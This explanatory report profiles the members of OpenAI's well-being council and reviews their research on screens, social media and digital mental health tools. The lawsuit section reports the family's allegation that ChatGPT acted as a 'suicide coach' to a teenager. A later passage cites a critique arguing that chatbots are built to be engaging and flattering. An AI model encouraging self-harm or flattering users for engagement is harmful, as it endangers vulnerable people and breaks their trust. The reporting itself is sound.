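# The members of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and their research

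## The eight original members and why OpenAI chose them

The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is a group of outside specialists who advise OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, on how its products affect people's emotions, motivation and mental health. OpenAI announced the council on October 14, 2025, with eight members. Most of them are researchers who had spent years studying similar effects of phones, games and social media. They advise on ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and Sora, OpenAI's short-video app.

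The council advises OpenAI but has no power over what the company does. In its announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI asked the members to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but remained responsible for its decisions. Six weeks earlier, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it had said that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions and that OpenAI would remain accountable for them. The company promised to share "what comes out of this work" but did not commit to publishing the members' advice or giving reasons when it declines to follow it.

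The members take part in regular check-ins and recurring meetings. They met the OpenAI teams they would advise at the first in-person session, held the week before the announcement. The agenda included how an AI should behave in sensitive situations, what safeguards might help, and what well-being consists of.

### The members in October 2025

| Member | Post | Field | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
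| David Bickham | Research director, Digital Wellness Lab, Boston Children's Hospital; assistant professor, Harvard Medical School | Young people's social media use, mental health and development | Surveys of young people |
| Mathilde Cerioli | Chief scientific officer, everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI and children | Children's cognitive and emotional development | Reviews of other people's research |
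| Munmun De Choudhury | Professor of interactive computing, Georgia Tech | Computational mental health: software that looks for signs of mental health in digital records | Online posts and other records |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Professor of psychology, Hunter College; co-founder and chief scientific officer, Arcade Therapeutics | Emotion and technology; games for mental health | Experiments and trials |
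| Sara Johansen | Clinical assistant professor, Stanford University | Psychiatry and mental health technology | Clinical practice |
| David Mohr | Professor, Northwestern University; director, Center for Behavioral Intervention Technologies | Digital interventions: apps, games, websites or text-message programs that prevent or treat a mental health problem | Randomized trials |
| Andrew Przybylski | Professor of human behaviour and technology, University of Oxford | Video games, social media and well-being | Large surveys and records of online behavior |
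| Robert K. Ross | Retired president and chief executive, The California Endowment | Pediatrics, public health and philanthropy | Public health practice and grant-making |

The kinds of evidence in the last column can support very different claims. Much of the older research concerns screen time, the hours a person spends on phones, computers, games or television, whatever they do there. Ignoring the activity makes screen time easy to measure, but the results are hard to interpret because an hour's video call with a grandparent counts the same as an hour of online gambling.

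Studies of screen time are often correlational, meaning researchers measure whether two things go together without changing either. If teenagers with more screen time also report lower mood, the screen time may be lowering their mood, low mood may be leading them to spend more time on screens, or poor sleep may be causing both. A correlational study cannot by itself show which explanation is right.

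A randomized trial can do better because researchers assign people by chance to a treatment (say, an app for depression) or a comparison group. Only chance separates the groups at the start, so if the trial is large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, the researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

In explaining its selection, OpenAI wrote that it had begun informally consulting "many of these experts" earlier in 2025, for instance while developing parental controls and the wording of the notices that parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. It did not identify which of the eight it had consulted.

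OpenAI then widened its search to psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and respond to computers, as it made the arrangement formal. It wrote that it wanted new perspectives on how people relate to technology and how technology affects them. It also included several people who understand how to build technology that supports healthy youth development, because teenagers use ChatGPT differently from adults.

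These reasons explain why OpenAI wanted a mix of disciplines, but not why it picked these eight people from the hundreds who work in the same fields. The company published no selection criteria and did not say who else it considered. The stated reasons fit most of the members in the table reasonably well. Bickham and Cerioli work on children and adolescents, Johansen is a psychiatrist, and De Choudhury's field is close to human-computer interaction.

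OpenAI's reasons for choosing the members fit Robert Ross least well. Ross trained as a pediatrician and received his medical degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 1980. According to the American Institutes for Research's short biography, *Robert K. Ross*, he was medical director of a school-based clinic program in Camden, New Jersey, and taught clinical medicine at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. He later served as health commissioner of Philadelphia and as director of San Diego County's Health and Human Services Agency. In 2000 he joined The California Endowment, a private foundation that works to improve Californians' health, and he led it until the fall of 2024, according to the Campaign for Grade-Level Reading's *Robert K. Ross*.

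Ross's public positions focus on the health of communities. *The Community Is Your Patient*, a profile The Pennsylvania Gazette published after his retirement, describes a record of health policy grants that centered on communities rather than individuals. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *Dr. Robert K. Ross, MD* lists the causes, which were often political: health coverage for undocumented residents and farmworkers, a more diverse health workforce, changes to school climate, and criminal justice reform aimed at improving health. None of these accounts mentions research on digital technology, and Ross has no known published position on screen time. He could bring the council experience of children's health in poor neighborhoods and of institutions that serve the public, on a scale no other member has.

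OpenAI also already knew Ross, having named him in April 2025 as one of four advisers to a commission on the future philanthropy of its nonprofit arm. The other advisers were the labor leader Dolores Huerta, the education executive Monica Lozano and the attorney Jack Oliver. The temporary commission had 90 days to make its suggestions, according to AM 590 The Answer's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*. Its convener, Daniel Zingale, had once been a senior vice president at The California Endowment, according to OpenAI's list of the advisers.

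At the time, OpenAI was trying to turn its business into a for-profit corporation, and Fortune (2025) interpreted the commission partly as a signal that the nonprofit would survive the change. This earlier work probably led to Ross's seat on the council, but OpenAI has not said so.

### The lawsuit and the federal inquiry

OpenAI's announcement mentions neither a lawsuit nor a regulator, though the company faced both at the time. On August 26, 2025, the Associated Press reported that a couple were suing OpenAI and its chief executive over the suicide of their son, Adam Raine, that April (O'Brien and Ortutay, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*, 2025). His father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate hearing on September 16 that the chatbot had begun as a homework helper and become "a confidant and then a suicide coach" (O'Brien, *ChatGPT went from homework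 helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach,’ parents testify*, 2025). These are the family's allegations, and OpenAI has said of the mental health suits against it that people should reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court.

In between, on September 11, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) confirms the date. The FTC asked how each company tests for harm before and after release, what it does to reduce harm to children, and how it makes money from users' engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the inquiry did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

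Some of the press read the council as a response to all this. Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* noted in its headline that the council followed the inquiry. ICT&Health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) gave growing criticism of AI's effects on young people as the reason for the council, but didn't cite OpenAI for this.

The FTC's inquiry cannot have caused OpenAI to create the council. On September 2, nine days before the FTC issued its orders, OpenAI had already used the council's full name in public and written that it began convening the group "earlier this year". The inquiry could have affected when OpenAI published the members' names and how prominently it announced them.

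The lawsuit is harder to rule out as an influence. The September 2 post came one week after the suit, and OpenAI did not say in which month it began working with the experts. In September it wrote that it had been convening a council, but in October it wrote that it had been consulting many of the experts informally and had since made the council formal. If the October account is more exact, the informal advice may well have come before the suit and the formal council after it.

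The idea that OpenAI wanted the council partly for protection, in court or before regulators, is an inference from timing. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, made a related complaint when OpenAI promised new safeguards for teenagers hours before the Senate hearing. He told O'Brien that a splashy announcement on the eve of a damaging hearing was "a fairly common tactic". His remark came four weeks before OpenAI presented the council and is not evidence about it. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company can want good advice and want people to know that it is taking some.

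### No specialist in suicide prevention

Given the lawsuit, the lack of a suicide prevention specialist stood out. The technology news site Ars Technica found the omission striking, ICT&Health reported on October 23, 2025. The criticism is accurate, judging by the members' professional positions and OpenAI's descriptions of them. Those descriptions mention depression, anxiety, social media and child development, but not suicide. The word was also absent from the rest of the announcement as it appeared in June 2026.

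OpenAI's closest answer is a second body, the Global Physician Network, which it described in the same announcement. The network includes more than 250 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that more than 90 of them, including psychiatrists, pediatricians and general practitioners, had contributed to its research on how its models should behave in conversations about mental health. It also said it was adding clinicians with expertise in eating disorders, substance use and adolescent health. In October, it said that mental health clinicians and researchers in the network were helping to shape the models' behavior and testing ChatGPT's responses, with work spanning psychiatry, psychology, pediatrics and crisis intervention.

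The council considers the broad approach to well-being, while the clinicians in the network work on how the model responds when a user is in danger. This is a fair argument for placing a suicide specialist in the network rather than on the council, but it has two weaknesses. First, the council's own agenda includes safeguards for sensitive situations, and some of its members had already advised on notices to parents about a teenager in acute distress, which is very close to suicide prevention. Second, OpenAI's posts describe the network by headcount and specialty, without names, so an outsider cannot tell how many of its clinicians work on suicide or how much their advice influences OpenAI.

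Some people in the field were not reassured about OpenAI's safety work in general. In November 2025, an opinion piece in Psychiatric Times (2025) dismissed the company's efforts as "meaningless public relations gestures toward safety". It drew on advice from Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has worked in suicide prevention research and practice for decades, about what a safer chatbot would do for suicidal users. The piece argued that such a chatbot would be less engaging and less flattering, and therefore less profitable. If so, the obstacle is commercial, and adding another specialist to an advisory council would not remove it.

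OpenAI has kept both bodies. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) named the council and the physicians as advisers on an upcoming feature that lets adult users choose a trusted person to receive notifications. It also reported that a court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more.

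### From eight names to six

The list on OpenAI's website has since shrunk from eight members to six. In October 2025, the trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health included Stanford and Oxford among the members' institutions in *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. By June 2026, both universities were gone from OpenAI's page, along with the entries for Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. The page was still dated October 14, 2025, and OpenAI still thanked "this initial group" without noting that the group had changed.

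OpenAI has not publicly given a reason or date for either removal. Its *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), published on August 6, lists Johansen as OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy. The company did not mention there when she took the job or that she had sat on the council, so any link between the job and her removal is unconfirmed. OpenAI has published nothing further about Przybylski.

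## Surveys and online records: Przybylski, Bickham and De Choudhury

Andrew Przybylski, David Bickham and Munmun De Choudhury mostly study people through surveys, diaries, online posts and records of play, and seldom assign anyone to a treatment. Przybylski, who was no longer on OpenAI's list of council members by June 2026, has argued for years that claims about the harm of screens go beyond the data. Bickham regards some media use as a risk factor for depression. De Choudhury has mostly studied whether software can detect from people's posts that they are unwell.

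### Przybylski and the 0.4%

Much of the dispute over the size of the harm concerns a paper that Przybylski and the psychologist Amy Orben published in January 2019. They were worried that large public surveys give researchers too much freedom. When a survey has dozens of questions about mood and several about technology, a researcher can choose which to combine. With tens of thousands of respondents, even a tiny correlation will pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a researcher can easily find a "significant" harm and publish it.

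Orben and Przybylski therefore used specification curve analysis, in which researchers run every defensible analysis of the data and report the full range of results. Orben explains the method in *Improving Transparency*, the chapter of her thesis based on the paper. The analyses differed in which questions counted as well-being, which counted as technology use, and whether they adjusted for background factors such as household income. For example, one analysis might relate gaming hours to self-esteem without any adjustment, and another might relate social media hours to sadness with adjustment.

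They applied this to two American surveys and one British one, covering 355,358 adolescents between 2007 and 2016. One American survey allowed 372 analyses and the other 40,966. The British one allowed more than 600 million, so they ran 20,004. In all three surveys the median association between technology use and well-being was negative, and technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variance in well-being. Variance explained is the share of the differences between people on one measure that goes along with differences on another.

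To see how little that is, suppose teenagers average 50 on a well-being scale, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 points. Guessing 50 for every teenager would typically be off by 10 points. Knowing how much each teenager used technology would reduce the typical error to 9.98 points.

Orben and Przybylski also compared technology use with other factors in the same surveys. In one American survey, being bullied had a negative association with well-being 4.3 times as large as that of technology use, and eating potatoes had one about 0.9 times as large. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a more negative association with well-being than technology use did. They concluded that the effects of technology use were too small to warrant policy change, although Orben wrote "probably too small" in her thesis.

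The potato comparison shows only that weak correlations are common in big surveys, not that technology is harmless. The 0.4% is also a median over many kinds of use. In the British survey, the figure for hours of social media alone was 0.9%, according to Orben's chapter. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, pointed out that the study measured how long teenagers used technology but not how they used it.

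Przybylski had already found reason to doubt that the relationship is a straight line. In 2017 he and the psychologist Netta Weinstein used data from 120,115 British 15-year-olds to test the Goldilocks hypothesis, that moderate screen time may be harmless or even helpful while too much does damage. According to *Positive Effects of Digital Technology Use by Adolescents*, a literature review, they found that moderate use was associated with better well-being. On a weekday, moderate use meant, for example, less than 1 hour 40 minutes of video games or less than 1 hour 57 minutes on a smartphone. Orben's thesis instead describes the result as no correlation for moderate use and possibly a small negative one at very high levels. On either account, the 2019 study will tend to understate what happens to the heaviest users, because it fitted straight lines through all teenagers.

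### The objection that averages hide the harm

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, think Orben and Przybylski got a small number because they combined things that should be analyzed separately. Orben and Przybylski put television and social media into the same measure and boys and girls into the same sample. They also mixed symptoms of depression with questions such as how pupils felt about their schoolwork. If the harm falls mainly on girls who use social media heavily, each of these choices makes it look smaller.

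Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues re-ran the method on the same three surveys in *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use Is Linked to Poor Mental Health* (2022). They found median associations between −0.11 and −0.24 for girls and social media, compared with about −0.01 to −0.04 for all technology in the original analysis. An association of −0.24 means that girls whose social media use is one standard deviation above average score about a quarter of a standard deviation below average on mental health. Across the new range, social media use explains roughly 1% to 6% of the variance in girls' mental health scores.

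They had made a similar complaint about another paper by Orben and Przybylski, based on time diaries. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, plotted the main dataset from that paper and found that twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed. Haidt and Zach Rausch extended the case in their chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026). They cite an analysis of the same British cohort that Orben and Przybylski used, in which girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent less than one. The figure for girls who slept under seven hours a night was 2.45.

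Both sides can be right about the arithmetic. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 100 use social media heavily. Of those 100, 20 are depressed, compared with 90 of the other 900. Heavy users are then twice as likely to be depressed, yet heavy use explains less than 1% of the variance in depression, because most depressed teenagers aren't heavy users and most heavy users aren't depressed. A health official would still care a great deal about the doubling if heavy use causes it.

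The best reply from Przybylski's side concerns that proviso. In the British survey, the median association shrank from −0.068 to −0.005 once Orben and Przybylski adjusted for background factors. It also fell to about zero when parents, rather than the teenagers, rated the teenagers' well-being. One possible reason is that unhappy teenagers give gloomier answers to every question, including the one about hours online.

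The adjustments are also open to challenge. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, an article on possible mechanisms, objects that some studies adjust for factors through which social media may cause harm. If social media makes a girl dislike school and this makes her unhappy, adjusting for her attitude to school hides part of the harm. The British adjustments included attitude to school. I put less weight on the parents' ratings than I otherwise would because parents often fail to notice depression.

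Przybylski's later work supports part of the objection. He and Orben worked on a large British study which found that the link between social media and well-being depends on age, and that girls are particularly sensitive between 11 and 13 and boys between 14 and 15. In 2025 he also co-wrote *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions*, a study of 3,340 British adolescents. Those with a diagnosable condition spent more time on social media and were less happy with the number of friends they had online. The researchers surveyed them only once, so the condition may have come before the heavy use.

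The editors of the World Happiness Report took a position between the two camps, concluding that heavy users are at risk, especially in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, and that heavy use is an important reason, among many, why young people there have become less happy. Averages also hid differences among heavy users in the report's data. In *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026) examined a survey of more than 270,000 teenagers in 47 countries. They found that a larger share of the heaviest users than of light users were at the bottom of the life satisfaction scale, but a larger share were also at the very top.

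### Three expert reports and the case for caution about bans

In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, a chapter in the same volume, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) asked why three American bodies had interpreted the research on social media so differently. The US Surgeon General's office wanted to limit children's access. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The American Psychological Association (APA) called social media neither inherently beneficial nor harmful.

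Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski counted 617 different journal articles cited across the three bodies' reports. Only four, under 1%, appeared in all three. But the reports differed greatly in length. The National Academies cited 527 journal articles and the Surgeon General's office 64, so at most about a tenth of the 617 could have appeared in all three.

They found a more troubling problem when they checked individual citations. The APA wrote that endless scrolling is particularly risky for young people because they are worse than adults at stopping, but the study it cited was about self-control among Mexican-American teenagers and drew no conclusions about social media. Of the 355 articles mainly about social media's effects, only 17% used methods that could plausibly support a causal claim.

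Przybylski's view of bans follows from this. In December 2025, Australia raised the minimum age for ten social media platforms from 13 to 16, and other countries are planning similar rules. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies based on overstated evidence may fail or do unintended harm. Their argument is about the burden of proof and leaves open whether a ban would work. The U.S. Surgeon General's office puts that burden on the other side, saying the evidence is insufficient to conclude that social media is safe enough for children. Its broader *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* describes the evidence of risks to children's health as mounting.

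### Bickham's handheld computers

Nearly all of these surveys rely on people to estimate their own screen time, which people do badly. Bickham's research addresses this weakness. *Media use and depression* (Bickham, Hswen and Rich, 2015) followed 126 adolescents aged 12 to 15 from a small city in the northeastern United States. In 2009 each carried a handheld computer that beeped four to seven times a day, at random moments outside school, to prompt them to report what they were doing. They answered 66% of the signals. They also estimated their usual media use in a questionnaire, and most filled in diaries in 15-minute blocks.

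The questionnaire and the diaries gave very different results. The adolescents averaged 3.9 hours a day on their phones according to the questionnaire and 1.7 according to the diaries. For television, the questionnaire figure was lower, at 1.9 hours compared with 3.1 in the diaries. Measurement error of this kind usually weakens correlations, so it may partly explain the small correlations in the big surveys.

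A year later, 103 of the adolescents answered the depression questions again. Those who had more often been watching television or using a phone when signaled were more depressed at follow-up, even after the researchers adjusted for initial depression. The associations were about 0.21 for television and 0.22 for phones, several times larger than the medians in the 2019 study. Music, video game and computer use did not predict later depression.

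The study was carefully designed, but its sample was very small. The researchers tested five kinds of media, each measured in three ways, and only two of the 15 results were statistically significant after they adjusted for earlier depression. About one would be expected by chance. The questionnaire and diary results for television and phones pointed in the same direction as the signal results, which supports the finding. But in 2009 the adolescents used their phones mainly for texting (73% of the occasions) and talking (21%), so the study provides little evidence about Instagram or TikTok.

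Bickham and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the study adds to evidence that television and phone use "contribute to development of depressive symptoms". Przybylski would probably reject that wording for a correlation in about 100 people. Bickham's team also reported that adolescents with more household rules about television were less depressed a year later, although those with more rules about video games tended to be more depressed. The team suggested teaching parents to manage media use.

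The Digital Wellness Lab, where Bickham is research director, takes a milder view than the 2015 paper might suggest. In its response to the *Surgeon General's Advisory on Social Media and Youth Mental Health*, the lab sees enormous opportunity for good experiences online, provided that young people learn the necessary skills, designers keep young people in mind and adults pay attention.

The lab was "thrilled" that the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory cited its August 2022 survey of young people. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski criticize the same advisory for sometimes presenting findings selectively. Bickham's side of the field treats the evidence of risk as good enough to act on at home and in product design, while Przybylski wants stronger evidence before anyone makes policy.

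### De Choudhury and depression on Twitter

De Choudhury's best-known study in computational mental health is *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (2013), which she wrote with Michael Gamon, Scott Counts and Eric Horvitz. They recruited people through a crowdsourcing website, gave them a standard depression questionnaire, and asked whether and when a doctor had diagnosed them with depression. Some also agreed to share their Twitter accounts.

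The researchers collected posts that people with depression had written in the year before it began. For each participant, they measured how much the person posted and at what hours, how often they replied to others, how negative their language was, who was in their network, and whether they mentioned antidepressants. They then trained a program on data from some participants and tested it on others, and it classified about 70% of them correctly. People who later became depressed tended to be less socially active and more negative in their posts.

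That result is less impressive than it sounds, because 171 of the 476 participants were depressed, and a program that labeled everyone as not depressed would have been right 64% of the time. Screening the public would be harder. If 100 of 1,000 users were depressed, a program that caught 70% of them and correctly cleared 70% of the rest would flag 70 users who were depressed and 270 who were not, so about four in five of the people it flagged would not be depressed.

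De Choudhury later helped expose a deeper problem with how studies in the field identify illness. Many count people as ill because they wrote that they had a diagnosis or followed accounts about an illness, without examining them. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Sindhu Ernala, De Choudhury and colleagues used such signals to train programs to identify schizophrenia, then tested them on real patients. The programs did well on data like those they had learned from but poorly on the patients. They had apparently learned to recognize people who talk about schizophrenia online rather than people who have it.

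Her research also comes closer to suicide prevention than OpenAI's description of her suggests. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, cites two papers she co-wrote on suicidal thoughts among people who post about mental health. One is about detecting a shift toward such thoughts, and the other is about how supportive comments affect the risk. She is not a clinician, but both papers are relevant to what a company might notice in its users' messages.

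More recently, De Choudhury has studied chatbots. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2025), which she wrote with Mohit Chandra and others, drew on workshops and a survey of 283 people with experience of mental health problems. The researchers listed 19 kinds of chatbot behavior that can cause psychological harm and 21 kinds of harm. Companies can use the list to decide what to test for, but it doesn't show how often the harms occur.

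She thinks there can be benefits despite the risks. In April 2025 she told The New York Times that a bond with a machine can be better than no connection at all. This is plausible for someone who would otherwise have nobody to talk to, but it doesn't settle what happens when a chatbot takes up time that a person would have spent with friends.

### From prediction to cause

Posts written before a depression begins can help predict it without having caused it. Someone becoming depressed may sleep badly, and so post at 3 a.m. Bickham's study has the same problem, even though he measured media use a year before depression. Adjusting for earlier depression helps, but a troubled home, for example, could lead a child both to watch more television and to become depressed. Bickham and his colleagues noted that they had not measured depression in the parents.

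Comparing people with themselves can rule out some of these explanations. If a girl is less satisfied with her life after periods when she uses social media more than usual, her family background can't easily explain it, because it hasn't changed. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019) made this comparison in *Social media’s enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, using surveys that followed the same adolescents over time. They found effects that were "small at best", ran in both directions between social media use and life satisfaction, and differed between girls and boys.

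In 2022 Przybylski and three colleagues took the same approach to video games, with better measurements. Game companies gave them the play records of 38,935 people across seven games, so they did not have to rely on players' estimates of their hours. The players answered questions about their well-being three times over six weeks. The researchers found that playing time had little or no effect on well-being. But the players had volunteered, and six weeks is too short to show harm that develops slowly. The study also did not cover social media.

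Comparing people with themselves still can't rule out a cause that changes over time. A girl whose friends drop her may spend more time online and feel worse in the same month. Only an experiment deals with such causes directly. Haidt and Rausch cite a pooled analysis of 32 randomized trials, with 5,544 participants, in which people cut back on social media. On average, depression fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski object that people who quit for a few weeks still live among friends who haven't. Such trials can't test what would happen if a whole school logged off.

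## Trials, clinical practice and reviews: Mohr, Dennis-Tiwary, Johansen and Cerioli

David Mohr and Tracy Dennis-Tiwary run trials of mental health software they helped build. Sara Johansen, whom OpenAI no longer listed as a council member by June 2026, set up a clinic that combines such software with therapy. Mathilde Cerioli reviews research on children and AI and recommends how chatbots should behave with teenagers.

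A randomized trial can show that a treatment caused an improvement, at least in the people who took part. Clinic staff learn what goes wrong with real patients, but they can't tell how those patients would have done without the clinic. Reviewers can gather scattered findings and point out gaps, but filling those gaps requires new studies.

### Mohr and the apps that people abandon

Most people who download a mental health app soon stop using it. In *Integration of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a talk from about 2024, Johansen cited a study in which median retention was just under 4% after 15 days.

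Mohr has two explanations for this. One is that the apps are poorly suited to phones. Mohr, Tomasino and colleagues (2017), in *IntelliCare*, noted that designers tended to carry over educational material from treatments developed elsewhere, while people use their phones often and briefly. His team therefore built IntelliCare, a suite of 12 small apps that each teach one skill, such as relaxation.

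The other explanation is that nobody notices when a user gives up. Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011), in *Supportive Accountability*, argued that people persist when they expect to account for their actions to a coach they see as trustworthy, benevolent and expert. The coach and patient should agree on clear expectations about the process, such as opening the app four times a week, rather than about results outside the patient's control, such as feeling better by Friday. Mohr and his co-authors found little useful clinical research on this and drew mainly on organizational psychology, theories of motivation and studies of communication by computer, so their model was a hypothesis that still needed testing.

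Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations*, tested coaching and app recommendations in a trial of 301 people with depression or anxiety. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive coaching, weekly recommendations to try different apps, both or neither. All four groups received IntelliCare for eight weeks, and the researchers followed them for another six months. According to *Clinically Meaningful Use of Mental Health Apps and its Effects on Depression*, IntelliCare coaches mostly sent two or three short text messages a week.

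Depression and anxiety fell in all four groups. Anxiety fell further among people with a coach, but the extra benefit for depression was not statistically significant. The trial modestly supports coaching but provides much weaker evidence for the apps, because every group had them. People tend to join a depression trial when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved over eight weeks anyway.

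Johansen described another study from Mohr's center that compared digital and ordinary cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. One group had ordinary sessions. The other started with a digital program and a coach, and the 20% who needed more help moved up to ordinary sessions. Six months after treatment, the two groups' depression scores did not differ significantly. Therapists spent about five hours on each patient in the digital program and ten on each in ordinary therapy. If the result holds up elsewhere, a clinic could treat many more people with the same staff.

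Mohr also co-wrote a 2023 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, on AI chatbots for mental health. In her review, Cerioli cites it as evidence that chatbots may reduce depression and distress in some settings. She also notes that the studies were short, differed greatly and covered safety only to a limited extent. The meta-analysis can contain little or nothing about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only in late 2022.

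### Depression and the phone's location

Mohr's group has also tried to detect depression without asking people questions. For *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (2015), Saeb, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 adults to carry phones that recorded their location and phone use. The idea is that depressed people go out less, visit fewer places and keep less regular hours.

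The early results were encouraging. In *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity*, Saeb, Lattie and colleagues (2016) repeated the analysis with 48 college students over ten weeks. Several measures of movement again correlated with depression scores, at between −0.43 and −0.46. These correlations correspond to roughly 18% to 21% of the variance in those scores, compared with the 0.4% that Orben and Przybylski found for technology use and well-being. But the sample was very small, so a correlation of −0.46 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.66.

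Larger studies have had less clear results. *Evaluation of Changes in Depression, Anxiety, and Social Anxiety* followed 282 adults for 16 weeks to see whether changes in behavior came before changes in symptoms. Among people with several conditions, a drop in a measure of the locations they visited tended to precede worse depression, with a correlation of −0.36. An increase in exercise did too (0.39), the opposite of what most clinicians would expect. The researchers compared many kinds of behavior with several symptoms in four groups of people, so some of these results may be due to chance.

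In *Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study in Patients With Major Depressive Episodes*, none of five location measures significantly predicted how severe a person's depression was, although the length of phone calls did. Phone location may still help researchers who study large groups, but on this evidence it would be a poor basis for telling one person that she is depressed.

### Dennis-Tiwary's attention game

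Anxious people tend to notice threats first. When shown an angry face and a neutral one, they look at the angry one sooner or for longer. Attention bias modification is computerized training meant to weaken this habit. In the usual version, two faces appear and vanish, then a small target appears where one of them was, and the user responds to it as quickly as possible. Because the target always replaces the neutral face, the user gradually learns to look away from the threat.

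The exercise is extremely dull, so Dennis-Tiwary's team turned it into a phone game, now sold as Personal Zen. The review *Gamified Cognitive Bias Modification Interventions for Psychiatric Disorders* describes the game. Two animated characters appear, then disappear into a hole, and a path of grass rustles behind one of them. The player traces the path with a finger and earns a red, purple or gold jewel depending on speed and accuracy.

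In the 2014 trial, Dennis-Tiwary and Laura O'Toole assigned anxious adults to the training game or to a placebo version in which the path did not steer attention away from threat. Participants played for 25 or 45 minutes and then did a stressful task in the laboratory. Those who played the real game reported less anxiety and showed less stress. The placebo is the trial's main strength, since both groups played what looked like the same game. But the researchers only tested the effect of a single session on the same day, so the trial doesn't show whether players would be less anxious a month later.

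Later evidence has been uneven, and papers that Dennis-Tiwary co-wrote describe it differently. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) Augments the Effects of Gamified, Mobile Attention Bias Modification*, Myruski, Cho and colleagues (2021) tested whether a weak electric current applied to the front of the head would strengthen the game's effects. They acknowledged "mixed and null findings" for attention training in general. *Mobile Attention Bias Modification Training Is a Digital Health Solution*, a pilot study in people whose multiple sclerosis began in childhood, states more confidently in its product description that Personal Zen can reduce anxiety and stress. The paper discloses that Dennis-Tiwary holds equity in the company that owns the game.

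Other researchers have taken up the method. *Efficacy and mechanisms underlying a gamified attention bias modification training* (Linke, Jones and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for a randomized trial in anxious young people, led from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Independent trials like this one are especially important because the treatment's inventor also sells it. For now, Personal Zen is a promising way to ease stress, but the evidence for it as a treatment for anxiety disorders is much weaker.

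### Dennis-Tiwary on phones and useful anxiety

Dennis-Tiwary has also studied how technology can interfere with relationships. In an experiment published in 2018, she, Sarah Myruski and colleagues had mothers play with their babies or toddlers, then look at a phone and stop responding, then play again. The children were more distressed and less cheerful while their mothers were looking at the phone. Children whose mothers reported using phones more in daily life recovered less well afterward.

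The experiment shows that a mother who suddenly stops responding upsets her child. Psychologists had known this for decades from the "still face" procedure, in which the mother keeps a blank expression. The experiment did not include a comparison with a mother absorbed in a book. The finding about daily phone use is correlational and could reflect other differences between families.

In a 2018 essay for The New York Times, Dennis-Tiwary argued that taking away teenagers' phones would not resolve their distress, partly because anxious teenagers may turn to their phones for relief. She does not conclude that phones explain the distress, which puts her closer to Andrew Przybylski than to Jonathan Haidt. Her view is a reasonable reading of the correlational studies, but her own experiments do not settle the question because none tested teenagers' phone use.

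Her 2022 book, *Future Tense*, argues more broadly that anxiety is useful. Anxiety is a feeling about an uncertain future, so it can push people to prepare for trouble and work toward something better. In her view, people who treat every anxious feeling as a symptom start to avoid it, and avoidance makes it worse. She distinguishes ordinary anxiety from a disorder that stops someone from living normally, so this view is compatible with the anti-anxiety game she invented. A chatbot that soothed every worry on request would be a problem on this view, even if its users felt better each time.

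### Johansen's clinic at Stanford

Johansen started the Stanford Digital Mental Health Clinic while training as a psychiatrist. Primary care doctors and other clinicians refer patients with depression or anxiety to the clinic, which treats them with a 12-week digital CBT program from the company Meru Health, sometimes along with the meditation app Headspace. After an intake appointment, patients have a second appointment about how to use the program, when in the day to use it and what might get in the way. They then use it every day and see a clinician by video every week or two. Meru Health and Headspace donated subscriptions to the clinic.

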